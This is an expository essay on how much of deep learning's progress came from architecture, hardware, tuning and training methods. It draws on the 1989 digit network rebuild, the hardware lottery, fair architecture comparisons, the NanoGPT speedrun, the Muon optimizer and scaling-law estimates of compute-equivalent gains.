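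A network's nonlinear function can cause the vanishing gradients that Hochreiter analysed in 1991. Many early networks used the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), whose slope is never more than 0.25, so over ten layers the slopes alone can shrink a correction to a millionth of its size. The function max(0, x) has a slope of 1 for every positive input, and switching to it takes about one line of code.

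Hinton's more elaborate remedy in 2006 was pre-training, in which each layer first learned to model the output of the layer below without any labels. Backpropagation then only had to fine-tune the result. But according to the 2015 slides, backpropagation can work without pre-training. Pre-training helps mainly when a network has few labelled examples for its size, so it was largely a substitute for missing data.

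Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, showed that plain neural networks could set a record when trained on a faster chip. They used ordinary backpropagation, with no convolution and no pre-training. A graphics card made for video games ran it about 40 times as fast as a standard processor. Their best network had 12 million weights and misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals. Its error rate was 0.35 per cent, compared with the previous record of 0.39 per cent. Training took almost five days, so it would have taken about six months on the standard processor.

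The two small fixes were already in place, and only speed was still missing. The network's S-shaped function had a slope of about 1.1 at its centre, and its initial weights were close to the 1/√n rule for layers of that width. The program also stretched and rotated the training images in new ways on every pass, which gave it an almost endless supply of examples.

Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues won the ImageNet contest two years later. In the contest, a program gets five guesses at what a photograph shows. Their network was wrong on 16.4 per cent of the photographs, and the next best entry on 26.1 per cent. They trained it on 1.2 million labelled images, using graphics cards, max(0, x) and dropout. Because they made so many changes together, we can't tell from the result which of Hinton's reasons had mattered most.

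### A 1989 network with later techniques

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy separated some of these causes by rebuilding LeCun's 1989 network, which read handwritten digits from postcodes. Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023) is a set of teaching notebooks based on his rebuild.

The network had only 9,760 weights. LeCun's group trained it on 7,291 images of 16 × 16 pixels and tested it on another 2,007, of which it misread 5 per cent. Training took three days on a Sun workstation. Karpathy's laptop did the same work in 90 seconds, about 3,000 times as fast. The original images seem to be lost, so he shrank MNIST digits to the same size, and he guessed a few details of the design. His copy misread 4.09 per cent of its test images.

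Karpathy then kept the size of the network and the set of images fixed, and added techniques from later decades one after another.

| Change, added to those above it | Kind of change | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | | 4.09% |
| Loss based on log probability, with no squashing function at the output | Mainly objective | 4.38% |
| AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimizer | Optimizer | 3.59% |
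| Random shifts of the images by up to one pixel, and 60 passes instead of 23 | Data | 2.19% |
| Dropout, max(0, x) inside the network, and 80 passes | Training method and architecture | 1.59% |

Together the changes cut the error by about 60 per cent. Architecture contributed very little of that. Karpathy found that putting max(0, x) into the original network made no substantial difference by itself. The biggest gain came from shifting the images by a pixel. LeCun's group had all the mathematics for that in 1989, but 60 passes through the data would have taken their workstation about eight days.

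More data also helped. Training on 50,000 images reduced the error to 2.74 per cent with the 1989 method, and to 1.25 per cent with the later techniques added. But the run with the 1989 method made 100 passes through the data, so the network processed 5 million images instead of 168,000, which would have taken about three months on the Sun workstation. LeCun's group could hardly have used the extra data without a faster computer.

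Karpathy's test set is too small to settle the close comparisons. The difference between 4.09 and 4.38 per cent is about six images, which could easily be chance, and so could the gain from AdamW. The gains from the later steps are too large to be chance. He also reported every change on the same 2,007 images, which may make the changes he kept look better than they are.

A network this small also can't show the value of techniques that large networks need. Residual connections and layer normalisation mostly stabilise the training of much bigger models, so Karpathy expected no benefit from them here. He also tried a miniature image transformer with roughly as many weights and operations as the convolutional network. It did worse, but that doesn't show that transformers are worse at larger sizes.

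The experiment shows that the 1989 design could have performed much better, mostly through changes to how it was trained. Karpathy thought that further gains would need a larger network, and that if he had gone back to 1989, the limits of its computers would eventually have halted his progress. He also guessed that a visitor from 2055 would find the networks of 2022 familiar but tiny, and could halve their error by changing a few details.

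### The hardware lottery

A chip can be fast at one kind of calculation and slow at another, so the computers of a period suit some ideas better than others. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) gave this effect its name. An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Neural networks are her main example of an idea that hardware held back for decades. They consist mostly of matrix multiplications, which ordinary processors handle badly because all the data has to pass through one narrow channel between processor and memory. Researchers were asking for massively parallel machines in the early 1980s, but most of the special computers that companies built were suited to logic programs, and too few people bought them. Video games later created a mass market for graphics chips, which do many calculations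 in parallel. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

Earlier neural networks depended on their hardware even more directly. The weights of the perceptron, a 1950s learning machine, were adjustable resistors turned by motors (LeCun, 2019, *Deep Learning Hardware*).

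Hooker's more recent example of a design poorly suited to current chips is the capsule network, a 2017 vision design meant to cope better with rotated objects and with how an object's parts fit together. Its operations run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on graphics chips, which are built for matrix multiplication. Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have beaten convolution on a chip built for them, and Hooker admits that such counterfactuals are hard to study. Few people will pay to find out, because by her figures a new chip takes two to three years to develop and costs $30 million to $80 million.

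### Did the transformer win because of the chips?

The transformer replaced recurrent networks partly because graphics chips could process all the words in a text at once during training. If that was the only reason, a recurrent network that also trained in parallel should do about as well. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues at Apple built one in *ParaRNN* (2025).

A recurrent network normally computes its states, h_t = f(h_(t−1), x_t), one at a time. Danieli and colleagues instead guess all the states at once and then improve the guess with Newton's method, which dates from the seventeenth century. For each token, the program calculates how far the guess misses the equation, r_t = f(h_(t−1), x_t) − h_t, and the slope J_t of f at the guessed state. The corrections then follow

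δ_t = J_t δ_(t−1) + r_t

This is a linear recurrence like Mamba's, so a parallel scan can solve it. For 512 tokens, that takes 9 rounds instead of 512 steps.

Suppose a network computes each state from the previous state h and the current input x, using f(h, x) = x + 0.1h². If it starts at 0 and the inputs are 1, 1, 1, the true states are 1, 1.1 and 1.121. If the first guess is 1, 1, 1, applying f to the guessed previous states gives values that differ from the guess by 0, 0.1 and 0.1. The slope of f with respect to h is 0.2 at h = 1. Each correction is the difference plus the slope times the previous correction, so the corrections are 0, 0.1 and 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.12. The second guess is then 1, 1.1, 1.12, and another round gives the exact answer. The networks at Apple needed three rounds, and the method ran up to 665 times as fast as computing the states one at a time.

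With about 7 billion weights each, the adapted LSTM reached a perplexity of 9.16 and the transformer 9.55, while Mamba-2 did best at 8.62. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so lower is better. The LSTM did better than the transformer on some multiple-choice tests and worse on others. This is fairly good evidence for Hooker's view, since an older type of network roughly matched the transformer once it could use the same chips.

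But the network that did so was a modified version of the 1997 LSTM. To keep the scan practical, Danieli and colleagues stopped the memory units from influencing one another between time steps and left that mixing to later layers. They also put the LSTM inside a modern transformer's layout and added two parts from Mamba.

Parallel chips probably sped up the transformer's victory over the LSTM of its day, but the transformer also had an advantage that doesn't depend on them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared a plain LSTM with a modern transformer by the amount of arithmetic each needed, which leaves out any speed gained by doing the arithmetic in parallel. The LSTM still needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The LSTMs tested had at most about 20 million weights and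 none of Apple's modern additions, which may explain why the two results differ so much.

Current chips seem to make some useful designs impractical. *Latent Recurrent Transformer* (2026) describes a transformer in which each token also receives a state from the previous token. In small tests, exact step-by-step training gave the best results, but it needed 256 sequential stages for 256 tokens, which is far too slow for large models. An approximation with three stages kept about three quarters of the improvement.

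Transformers and linear recurrent models may also be able to compute less than general recurrent networks. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) cites theoretical work that puts them in weaker classes, though that work rests on unproven conjectures. Danieli and colleagues tested whether one-layer models could tell if a string contains an even or odd number of ones. Their recurrent networks got every answer right, while the transformer and Mamba-2 scored 53 and 51 per cent, hardly better than guessing.

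Graphics chips still account for roughly 80 per cent of AI processor revenue, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), but start-ups such as Etched are designing chips specifically for transformers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that such chips could lead researchers to neglect alternatives like text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it token by token. According to *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), a design that is cheap to train attracts more tools, engineering and investment, which make it cheaper still.

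*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) is more hopeful. It points out that researchers can also influence hardware, because writing algorithms for chips that don't exist yet creates a market for those chips.

So far the lock-in looks partial. K3's delta-rule layers, for example, became practical once researchers found a way to train them in parallel. *ParaTTT* (2026) takes a similar approach to memories that are themselves small networks, like the one in Titans, by repeatedly refining a guess in parallel. Designers can still use unusual ideas on current chips if someone rewrites them in a form that suits the hardware, and finding that form can itself be a discovery.

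### Today's chips or today's papers

In 2023, people reviewing the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate argued about whether researchers in 2008 would have made more progress with modern AI chips or with modern research papers.

The people who chose the papers said that researchers with the recipe for a small GPT could have built it within a year, using existing graphics cards or custom chips. Without the recipe, researchers with those chips would still have had to invent the transformer. Thinking up experiments, writing code and analysing results take longer than waiting for a training run.

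This is optimistic but not absurd. One participant had in mind GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion weights, which took about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP to train. The GTX 280, the 2008 graphics card that Cireşan's group used, could do at most about 10¹² operations per second. A thousand of them would have needed five and a half months to train GPT-J at full speed, and in practice probably a year or two. Training GPT-3 on the same cards would have taken ten years even at full speed.

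Chess gives some support to the same side. *Measuring hardware overhang* reports that a modern version of the program Stockfish, running on a desktop computer from 1994, plays as well as Deep Blue, the supercomputer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* describes the opposite test, in which an old program, Rebel 6, ran on a modern machine and lost all 1,000 games to Stockfish. But chess programs based on neural networks lose more of their strength on slow computers, so this evidence may apply less to language models, which are also neural networks.

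People who credited the chips pointed to the 2012 ImageNet winner, which used convolution, backpropagation and max(0, x), none of which its designers had invented. They also challenged people who disagreed to name anything important in deep learning that had worked without a lot of compute.

Measurements by Gundlach and colleagues also support the view that old ideas needed faster chips. They estimate that at small amounts of compute, the total gain from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023 was less than 100-fold. An H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, does roughly 1,000 times as many operations per second as a GTX 280. Better algorithms help far more at large scale, but researchers who had the papers without the chips could not have worked at that scale.

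The better answer probably depends on the field. In image recognition, the main ideas were almost twenty years old by 2008, so chips would have helped more. In language, nobody had yet put attention into a translation network, so researchers with only the chips would mostly have trained bigger versions of designs that benefit less from extra compute. Neither shipment would have included data, which Alexander Wissner-Gross has suggested is the real bottleneck. ImageNet, for example, only appeared in 2009.

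These cases show that the age of an idea is a poor guide to how easy the later progress was, because an old idea may still need a discovery before it works. Cireşan's digit reader needed little more than a faster chip, so the old idea was already almost complete. The LSTM took 28 years to reach 7 billion weights, and researchers first had to simplify its memory, borrow parts from newer designs and find a way to run it in parallel.

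The delays also weaken the lore that Hanson reported. A veteran who remembers an idea failing in 1990 knows only how it performed with the computers, data and initial weights of the time. By Hinton's own account, he and his colleagues misjudged why backpropagation had failed, even though they had worked on it themselves.

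## What differences remain when architectures are compared on equal terms

Papers that introduce an architecture nearly always report that it beats an older one. The researchers may have spent months tuning the new design but copied the old design's score from an earlier paper or run it with default settings. The new model may also have more weights, a longer training run or cleaner data. Any of these can make the new model score higher than the old one even if its architecture is no better.

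Unequal tuning alone can create a convincing gain. Suppose two designs are equally good, and each one's score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point as researchers vary settings such as dropout. If they report the best of 20 combinations of settings for the new design but try only one for the old design, the new design will appear about 1.9 points better on average.

The learning rate, which scales every change to the weights, can matter more than the design. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) measures how quickly models that make predictions from tables of data reach a target. Undoing a tenfold increase in the learning rate made the fastest version take more than three times as long, while undoing a change to the network's dimensions made it take 53 per cent longer. It is also hard to credit individual parts. A less precise number format cut training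 time by 17 per cent when added to a simple version, but the full version trained slightly faster without it.

A fair test gives every design the same data, compute and number of tuning trials. Researchers choose the settings on examples that are not in the final test, and they repeat the training with several random seeds because the initial weights and the order of the examples affect the score. They also have to decide whether models of "the same size" are those that use equal compute or equal memory. A mixture-of-experts model looks good at equal compute but much worse at equal memory, because it uses only a fraction of its weights for each token but has to keep all of them in memory.

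### Old designs with better tuning

In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017), Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom compared the LSTM with two newer recurrent designs, the recurrent highway network and a design found by an automated search at Google. They used an automatic tuner to choose the settings for all three. On Penn Treebank, a small collection of newspaper text, an LSTM with 24 million weights reached a perplexity of 58.3 (lower is better). The published figures for the newer designs were 65.4 and 62.4, and both improved with the new tuning but still scored worse than the LSTM. A large LSTM had scored 78.4 in 2014, so most of the progress since then had come from techniques that worked just as well with the old design. On a larger set of Wikipedia text, where tuning was more limited, the LSTM and the recurrent highway network scored nearly the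 same.

In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2018), Mario Lucic and colleagues at Google compared the original generative adversarial network with several later variants, giving each the same budget for hyperparameter search on four image datasets. With enough tuning and restarts, most variants reached similar scores. None consistently beat the 2014 version in which the generator maximises the log of the probability that the discriminator assigns to its images being real.

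In metric learning, a network learns to place similar images close together, for example two photographs of the same kind of bird. Papers had claimed to more than double the accuracy of a method from 2006. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020) found that some of these papers had used a stronger network for the new method than for the old one, and that many had chosen their settings using the test images. When it compared the methods with the same network and tuning, the differences in accuracy nearly disappeared.

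Most of the methods compared in these two studies differ in their training objective, although people often cite both studies as evidence that architecture hardly matters. Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested architecture more directly in 2021. They built several dozen published changes to the transformer into one program and trained each version on the same web text, mostly at around 220 million weights. Most of the changes made no meaningful difference. The exceptions included SwiGLU, RMSNorm and mixture of experts, all of which are now standard in open-weight models. Comparisons usually favor the new design, but this one trained every version with settings chosen for the original transformer, so a design that needed a different learning rate would have looked worse than it was.

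Some parts may also add little because they do the same job as parts already in the network. Philipp (2021), in *The Nonlinearity Coefficient A Practical Guide to Neural Architecture Design*, found that a simple method for controlling a network's nonlinearity supplied a large fraction of the benefit of normalisation layers, skip connections and particular nonlinear functions. If three parts mostly fix one problem, whichever a designer adds first will seem to be the important one. Philipp did not test large networks, and his guidelines include exhaustive tuning of the learning rate.

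Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI varied the transformer's shape in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). With the number of weights held nearly constant, a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. That sounds like a tie, but loss falls very slowly as compute grows. In their fitted law it is proportional to C^(−0.05), so the extra compute needed to make up a gap of 3 per cent is

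1.03^(1/0.05) = 1.03²⁰ ≈ 1.8

or about 80 per cent more. A difference in loss that looks negligible can therefore be expensive. The same paper also contains a clear difference between architectures. LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a text about as well as transformers did, but they stopped improving after fewer than 100 tokens, while transformers kept improving with more context.

### Convolution and attention in vision

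In 2020 a Google team cut images into patches and fed them to a transformer as if they were words. Such vision transformers soon beat convolutional networks at image recognition, and many researchers credited their attention mechanism. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Zhuang Liu and colleagues, 2022) challenged that explanation with a convolutional network called ConvNeXt.

"A ConvNet for the 2020s" started from ResNet-50, which classified 76.1 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly with one guess each. Training it with the methods then common for vision transformers, such as more passes over the data, AdamW and stronger distortion of the images, raised this to 78.8 per cent. The paper then changed the design step by step, with changes that included larger filters, fewer nonlinear functions and the type of normalisation used in transformers, and reached 82.0 per cent. Swin, a vision transformer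 that used about as much compute per image, scored 81.3 per cent.

Training accounts for 2.7 of the 5.9 points gained, and design for the other 3.2. The choice between convolution and attention had attracted the most interest but made little difference, while a dozen smaller design choices mattered a good deal. Researchers borrowed many of these from transformers, which is partly how the older convolutional networks caught up.

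Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind checked whether the tie held with far more compute. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), they trained convolutional networks on about four billion labelled images. Their best network reached 90.4 per cent on ImageNet, about the same as published vision transformers with similar compute budgets. They took the transformers' scores from other papers, so the two kinds of network may not have been tuned equally.

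### Ties that may not last

Two architectures can perform equally well as small models but differently as large ones. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Yi Tay and colleagues at Google compared ten architectures at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion weights. The best design changed with size. For instance, a transformer with a form of linear attention improved much less with size than the standard transformer did. The standard transformer improved the most reliably, although other designs beat it at some sizes.

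This is a serious problem for the sceptical studies, since we can infer little about models thousands of times larger from a tie at 24 million weights, or even at 220 million. It also fits the comparison by Gundlach and colleagues, in which the LSTM fell further behind the transformer as the target became harder. ConvNeXt and the work that followed it are stronger evidence of a real tie, because convolution matched attention across a wide range of sizes.

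Hybrids of linear and full attention are now the main candidates for matching the transformer with less compute. In one of the larger public tests, in 2024, Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia trained models of 8 billion weights on the same 3.5 trillion tokens. A pure Mamba-2 model did worse than the transformer at tasks that require exact copying, such as finding a number in a phone book. A hybrid with only a few attention layers beat the transformer on all twelve standard tests, by 2.65 points on average.

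In Moonshot's 2025 *Kimi Linear* experiments, the hybrid reached the same loss as the same model with full attention using about 14% less training compute. This gain is modest. The hybrid's larger advantage is that it uses less memory on long texts, which training loss doesn't measure.

MiniMax, another Chinese company, had the opposite experience. It had used hybrids in its earlier models but returned to full attention for M2 in October 2025. Its engineers said that smaller hybrids had seemed to match full attention on the usual tests, but larger ones were clearly worse at multi-step reasoning. Moonshot nevertheless built K3 as a hybrid. The two companies used different forms of linear attention and different data, so both may be right about their own models. The evidence so far favours hybrids for long texts and suggests only a small difference, in either direction, in how much a model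 learns from a given amount of compute.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is an open contest that holds the data, the target and the hardware fixed. Entrants train a language model on eight H100 chips until its loss on a set of web pages called FineWeb is at most 3.28, and the fastest training time wins. A model that gave every correct next token a probability of about 1 in 27 would have a loss of 3.28. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), entrants may change almost anything except the stream of text, and must submit enough runs to show at p < 0.01 that the average loss meets the target. One entrant got a faster time in January 2025 by dividing the text into tokens differently, but Jordan excluded that time from the official records because the entrant had changed the data.

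The starting point was Karpathy's May 2024 copy of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million weights and took 45 minutes to train. By early June 2026, the record was 79.7 seconds, 34 times as fast. An AI research system then cut it to 77.34 seconds, according to Wang (2026).

Six of the changes along the way, with the earlier work they drew on, were these:

| Record | Change | Time before and after | Gain in speed | Earlier source |
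|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Muon optimizer | 31.4 to 24.9 minutes | 26% | Shampoo optimizer, 2018; matrix method by Günther Schulz, 1933 |
| 5 | Squared max(0, x), normalised queries and keys, two smaller changes | 22.3 to 15.2 minutes | 47% | Primer, 2021; query-key normalisation, 2020 |
| 9 | Shortcuts from the input and for values, a cap on output scores, gradual start for momentum | 10.8 to 8.2 minutes | 32% | Value residuals and Google's Gemma 2, both 2024 |
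| 11 | Shortcuts from early to late layers, doubled learning rate | 7.8 to 7.2 minutes | 8% | U-Net, an image network, 2015 |
| 12 | FlexAttention, with much longer training sequences | 7.2 to 5.03 minutes | 43% | A PyTorch software library, 2024 |
| 62 | Lookup table for pairs of tokens | 5.6 seconds saved | 9% fewer steps | Hash embeddings, 2017; Engram, 2026 |

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) classes records 5, 8, 9 and 11 as architectural changes. Together they made training 2.3 times as fast, while all the records up to that point made it 6.3 times as fast. But record 11 also doubled the learning rate, and record 5 changed the initial weights, so architecture alone accounts for less than the 2.3-fold speedup.

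A later stretch of the contest looks similar. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, by one of the main contributors, estimates the effect of 16 changes that brought the record from about 3 minutes to 2 minutes 20 seconds in 2025. Of the 28 seconds these estimates add up to, about 10.5 came from changes to the network, if its schedule of attention windows counts as architecture, and 9 from software engineering. The rest came mostly from the choice of training passages and the size of the batches. One engineering change was to use 56 or 72 numbers instead of 64 in a small group of adjustable numbers in the model. This saved about 1.5 seconds, three times as much as a new gate on the attention heads, and the contributor was not sure why. Such a gain would probably disappear on a different chip.

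A researcher at METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, used an AI coding program to help classify 77 records set by 36 contributors according to where the ideas came from. The records covered a 31-fold speedup up to March 2026. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adaptations of existing work a further 3.0 times, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6 times. These factors multiply, so invention accounts for about a seventh of the total speedup on a logarithmic scale.

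Even the invented ideas often drew on earlier work. Record 62 counts as invented, although METR says it combines hash embeddings with ideas from Engram, the lookup memory that DeepSeek published the same month. ClassicLarry (2026), in *New Record*, credits the lookup table with 5.1 of the 5.6 seconds saved and a bug fix with the rest. The clearest exception is record 58, which changed how pairs of attention heads work together. METR found no clear precedent for it. On this evidence, the lore that Hanson reported holds for most of the contest, though about a third of the records after January 2025 introduced something METR considered new.

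The speedrun's history isn't a fair comparison of the old parts with the new ones, because each entrant could retune everything else when adding a change, and nobody recorded all the ideas that failed. *Speedrunning Relational Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026), which describes a similar contest, warns that its records are "not controlled comparisons" and uses a separate experiment with matched seeds to assign credit. The speedrun is good evidence of how much a whole recipe can improve when the data and the target stay fixed, but much weaker evidence about any single part of the recipe.

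It also covers only one small model. In October 2024, when the record recipe was about 3.5 times as fast as the original, Jordan used it to train a model with 1.5 billion weights. That model matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common sense and cost $233 to train. Karpathy's version cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. Jordan expects some of the tricks to fail at larger sizes, especially those that impose extra structure on the network, such as the cap on output scores.

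The amount of work needed to make progress in the contest has not become prohibitive. In July, METR (2026) reported interviews with two prolific contributors, whose answers imply that each further 1 per cent improvement takes about 16 hours of work.

### Does the best new optimizer survive a fair test?

Muon is the speedrun technique that has had the most success elsewhere. Moonshot used it to train Kimi K2, and Z.ai used it to train GLM-4.5. Muon treats the correction to each matrix of weights as a whole. The correction is usually strong in a few directions and weak in most others, and Muon makes the strengths roughly equal so that the model also learns from the weak directions.

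Suppose a correction has strengths of 10 and 0.1 in two directions. Muon first divides by the overall size, which leaves about 1 and 0.01. It then replaces each strength s five times by

3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

The strength that started at 0.01 goes to 0.03, 0.12, 0.40, 1.09 and then 0.70. The one that started at 1 also ends at 0.70. An exact method would set both to 1, but Jordan says one would have been too slow to be useful. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse had suggested this kind of iteration in 2024 for running Shampoo. They had also pointed out that Shampoo makes the same equalised step when its memory of past corrections is removed. Jordan and others found the three coefficients by experiment in an earlier speedrun on small images. Muon is therefore closely related to Shampoo, an existing optimizer, and was made fast enough to beat the standard one.

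A new optimizer's measured speedup depends on how well the older one was tuned. Moonshot reported in 2025 that the optimizer Muon needed only about half as much training compute as AdamW. Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford then compared ten optimizers in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), tuning each separately at several model sizes. They found that tuning the learning rate alone could make a commonly used AdamW recipe up to twice as fast for a small model. Compared with a well-tuned AdamW, the best newer optimizers, including Muon, were about 1.4 times as fast at 100 million weights and only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

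Another comparison found the opposite trend. *NorMuon* (2025) proposes a version of Muon that also evens out updates across individual units. To reach the same loss, Muon needed 6 per cent more steps than NorMuon with 124 million weights and 15 per cent more with 350 million. The two trends don't contradict each other, because Wen and colleagues measured the lead over AdamW, while *NorMuon* measured the lead over Muon. But *NorMuon* tests the method it proposes, so Wen and colleagues' result deserves more weight.

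Newer gains are even smaller. *Hybrid Momentum Methods for Optimizing Deep Learning Models* (2026) tests the HyMuon optimizer against Muon with the same network, data and batch size. Over eight seeds, HyMuon needed 3,200 steps to reach slightly lower loss than Muon had reached in 3,250, a saving of 1.54 per cent. The comparison is unusually careful, with ten public runs of a tuned Muon as the baseline.

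The established method can also have an unfair advantage. *The Newton-Muon Optimizer* (2026) points out that contributors tuned the later speedrun recipes so closely around Muon that a different optimizer has trouble beating them without extensive tuning of its own. The same may be true of the transformer, since engineers have spent nine years fitting chips, software and training recipes to it. Giving both designs the same number of tuning trials doesn't remove that head start. At the size of K3, nobody can afford to train a rival design twenty times to find its best settings, so developers have to choose based on tests of smaller models. Tay and colleagues found that the rankings from such tests may change with size.

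## How much of the gain in efficiency comes from architecture

If the ranking of two designs can change with size, the value of a design may also depend on size. Researchers usually measure that value by the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute it takes to do as well without the design. Most estimates give this gain as a single number, but recent experiments suggest that, at least for the transformer, it grows with the amount of compute.

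### Two scaling curves and one target

Gundlach and colleagues trained small LSTMs and small modern transformers on the same web text and fitted a scaling law to each type:

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

C is the training compute in FLOP. The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, since nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. For the transformer, A is 86.2 and α is 0.093. For the LSTM, A is 39.7 and α is 0.067. Solving for C gives the compute needed to reach a target:

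C = (A / (loss − 1.9))^(1/α)

| Target loss | Compute, transformer | Compute, LSTM | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 8.5 × 10¹⁵ | 7 |
| 4.4 | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ | 8.4 × 10¹⁷ | 25 |

Gundlach and colleagues report gains of 7.9 and 29 for these targets, presumably because they used unrounded coefficients.

The gain grows because the two curves have different slopes. If r is the part of the loss above 1.9, the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's is proportional to r^(1/0.093 − 1/0.067), or about r^(−4.2). Each time r halves, the gain becomes about 18 times larger.

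If the slopes were equal, the exponent of r would be zero and the gain would be the same at every target. For example, an older transformer with the same α of 0.093 but an A 10 per cent larger would always need 1.1^(1/0.093), or 2.8, times as much compute. On a graph with logarithmic axes, both curves are straight lines and the gain is the horizontal distance between them. If one line is steeper, its advantage grows as the target gets harder.

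### An average over 230 models

The best-known earlier estimate assumed something close to parallel lines. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, worked mostly from published results. They collected about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 that had scores on Wikipedia articles or on Penn Treebank, and fitted the law

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β

for N weights and D training tokens. They assumed that better algorithms act like extra weights and extra data, and let both grow by a fixed percentage every year. In the best fit, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, so it fell almost threefold a year. The 95 per cent interval for the halving time ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

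Between 2014 and 2023, this rate compounds to a gain of about 22,000-fold. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so on a logarithmic scale algorithms contributed about 70 per cent as much as compute. The ratio is similar in older fields such as chess and Go. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites a 2013 survey by Katja Grace, who found that gains from algorithms in such fields were roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from hardware.

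To isolate the transformer, Ho and colleagues multiplied the predicted loss by an extra constant for the 103 transformers in their data but not for the 127 other models, which were largely recurrent networks. The fitted constant lowered the loss by 4.6 per cent. Loss falls so slowly with compute that another architecture would need about 7.2 times as much compute to make up this difference, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. Because gains multiply, Ho and colleagues compared logarithms to find the transformer's share:

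ln 7 / ln 20,000 ≈ 0.20

The transformer therefore accounts for about 20 per cent of nine years of algorithmic gains, or nearly two years of progress.

A single constant can't represent an advantage that grows with scale. The estimated gain was 6.6 at 10²² FLOP and 7.2 at 10²⁵, but the formula allowed little change. Ho and colleagues also tried formulas in which the slopes could change, and these fitted almost as well, so the data could not show whether the advantage grows with scale. The transformers in the data were also newer than most of the other models, so the yearly trend may include some of their advantage. Ho and colleagues warn that no pair of models in their data shows a gain close to 22,000, and that some improvements may help only at large scale.

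### Seven, twenty or sixty

Gundlach and colleagues write that Ho and colleagues attribute a 60-fold gain in efficiency to the transformer, but Ho and colleagues estimate a 7.2-fold gain. The 60-fold figure probably comes from a Hernandez and Brown result that Ho and colleagues quote, in which a 2017 transformer matched Seq2Seq, a recurrent translation system from 2014, with 61 times less compute.

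The two numbers measure different things. The 61 compares two whole systems on one task, English-to-French translation, and includes everything that improved in three years, including attention, which Seq2Seq lacked. The 7.2 is an average advantage at predicting text over all the other architectures in the data, after subtracting the gains attributed to the yearly trend.

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) put the gain at a factor of 20 to 50, using translation results from Vaswani and colleagues (2017). For the lower figure, they divide 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the base transformer's 3.3 × 10¹⁸, which gives 23. They describe this as a comparison on French, but 7.7 × 10¹⁹ is the figure for the German system. The upper figure does come from French, where 1.2 × 10²¹ divided by 2.3 × 10¹⁹ is 52.

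Both calculations compare the transformer with an ensemble of convolutional networks, so they count the compute used to train several models. Against a single convolutional network, the ratios are 2.9 for German and 6.5 for French. These are lower bounds, because the transformer also translated better. Still, the estimate depends heavily on the comparison model, and a gain of about 7 is not obviously inconsistent with the translation results.

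### Changes that add little

Most changes to the transformer since 2017 have improved efficiency far less than the transformer itself did. Gundlach and colleagues took a modern transformer with 3.6 million weights, swapped one component at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| RMSNorm before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
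| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding instead of sine waves | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GELU, an earlier smooth function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalisation, both before the block | 1.09 |
| A different schedule for the learning rate | Under 1.05 |

Some of these changes have benefits that a FLOP count doesn't measure. RMSNorm, for example, can make training more stable and reduce the time each step takes.

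The gains also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with the older activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. If the separate gains multiplied, it would need 3.55 times as much compute as the modern version, but their fitted curves gave 1.33 times and a direct comparison of training runs gave 2.7. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might run worse than it did in a Model T because the parts around it don't fit it, so the swap would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

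To reach this target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer. Gundlach and colleagues then multiplied this gain by other studies' estimates for changes they had not tested: 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. The total is about 76. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000 is about 290 times larger.

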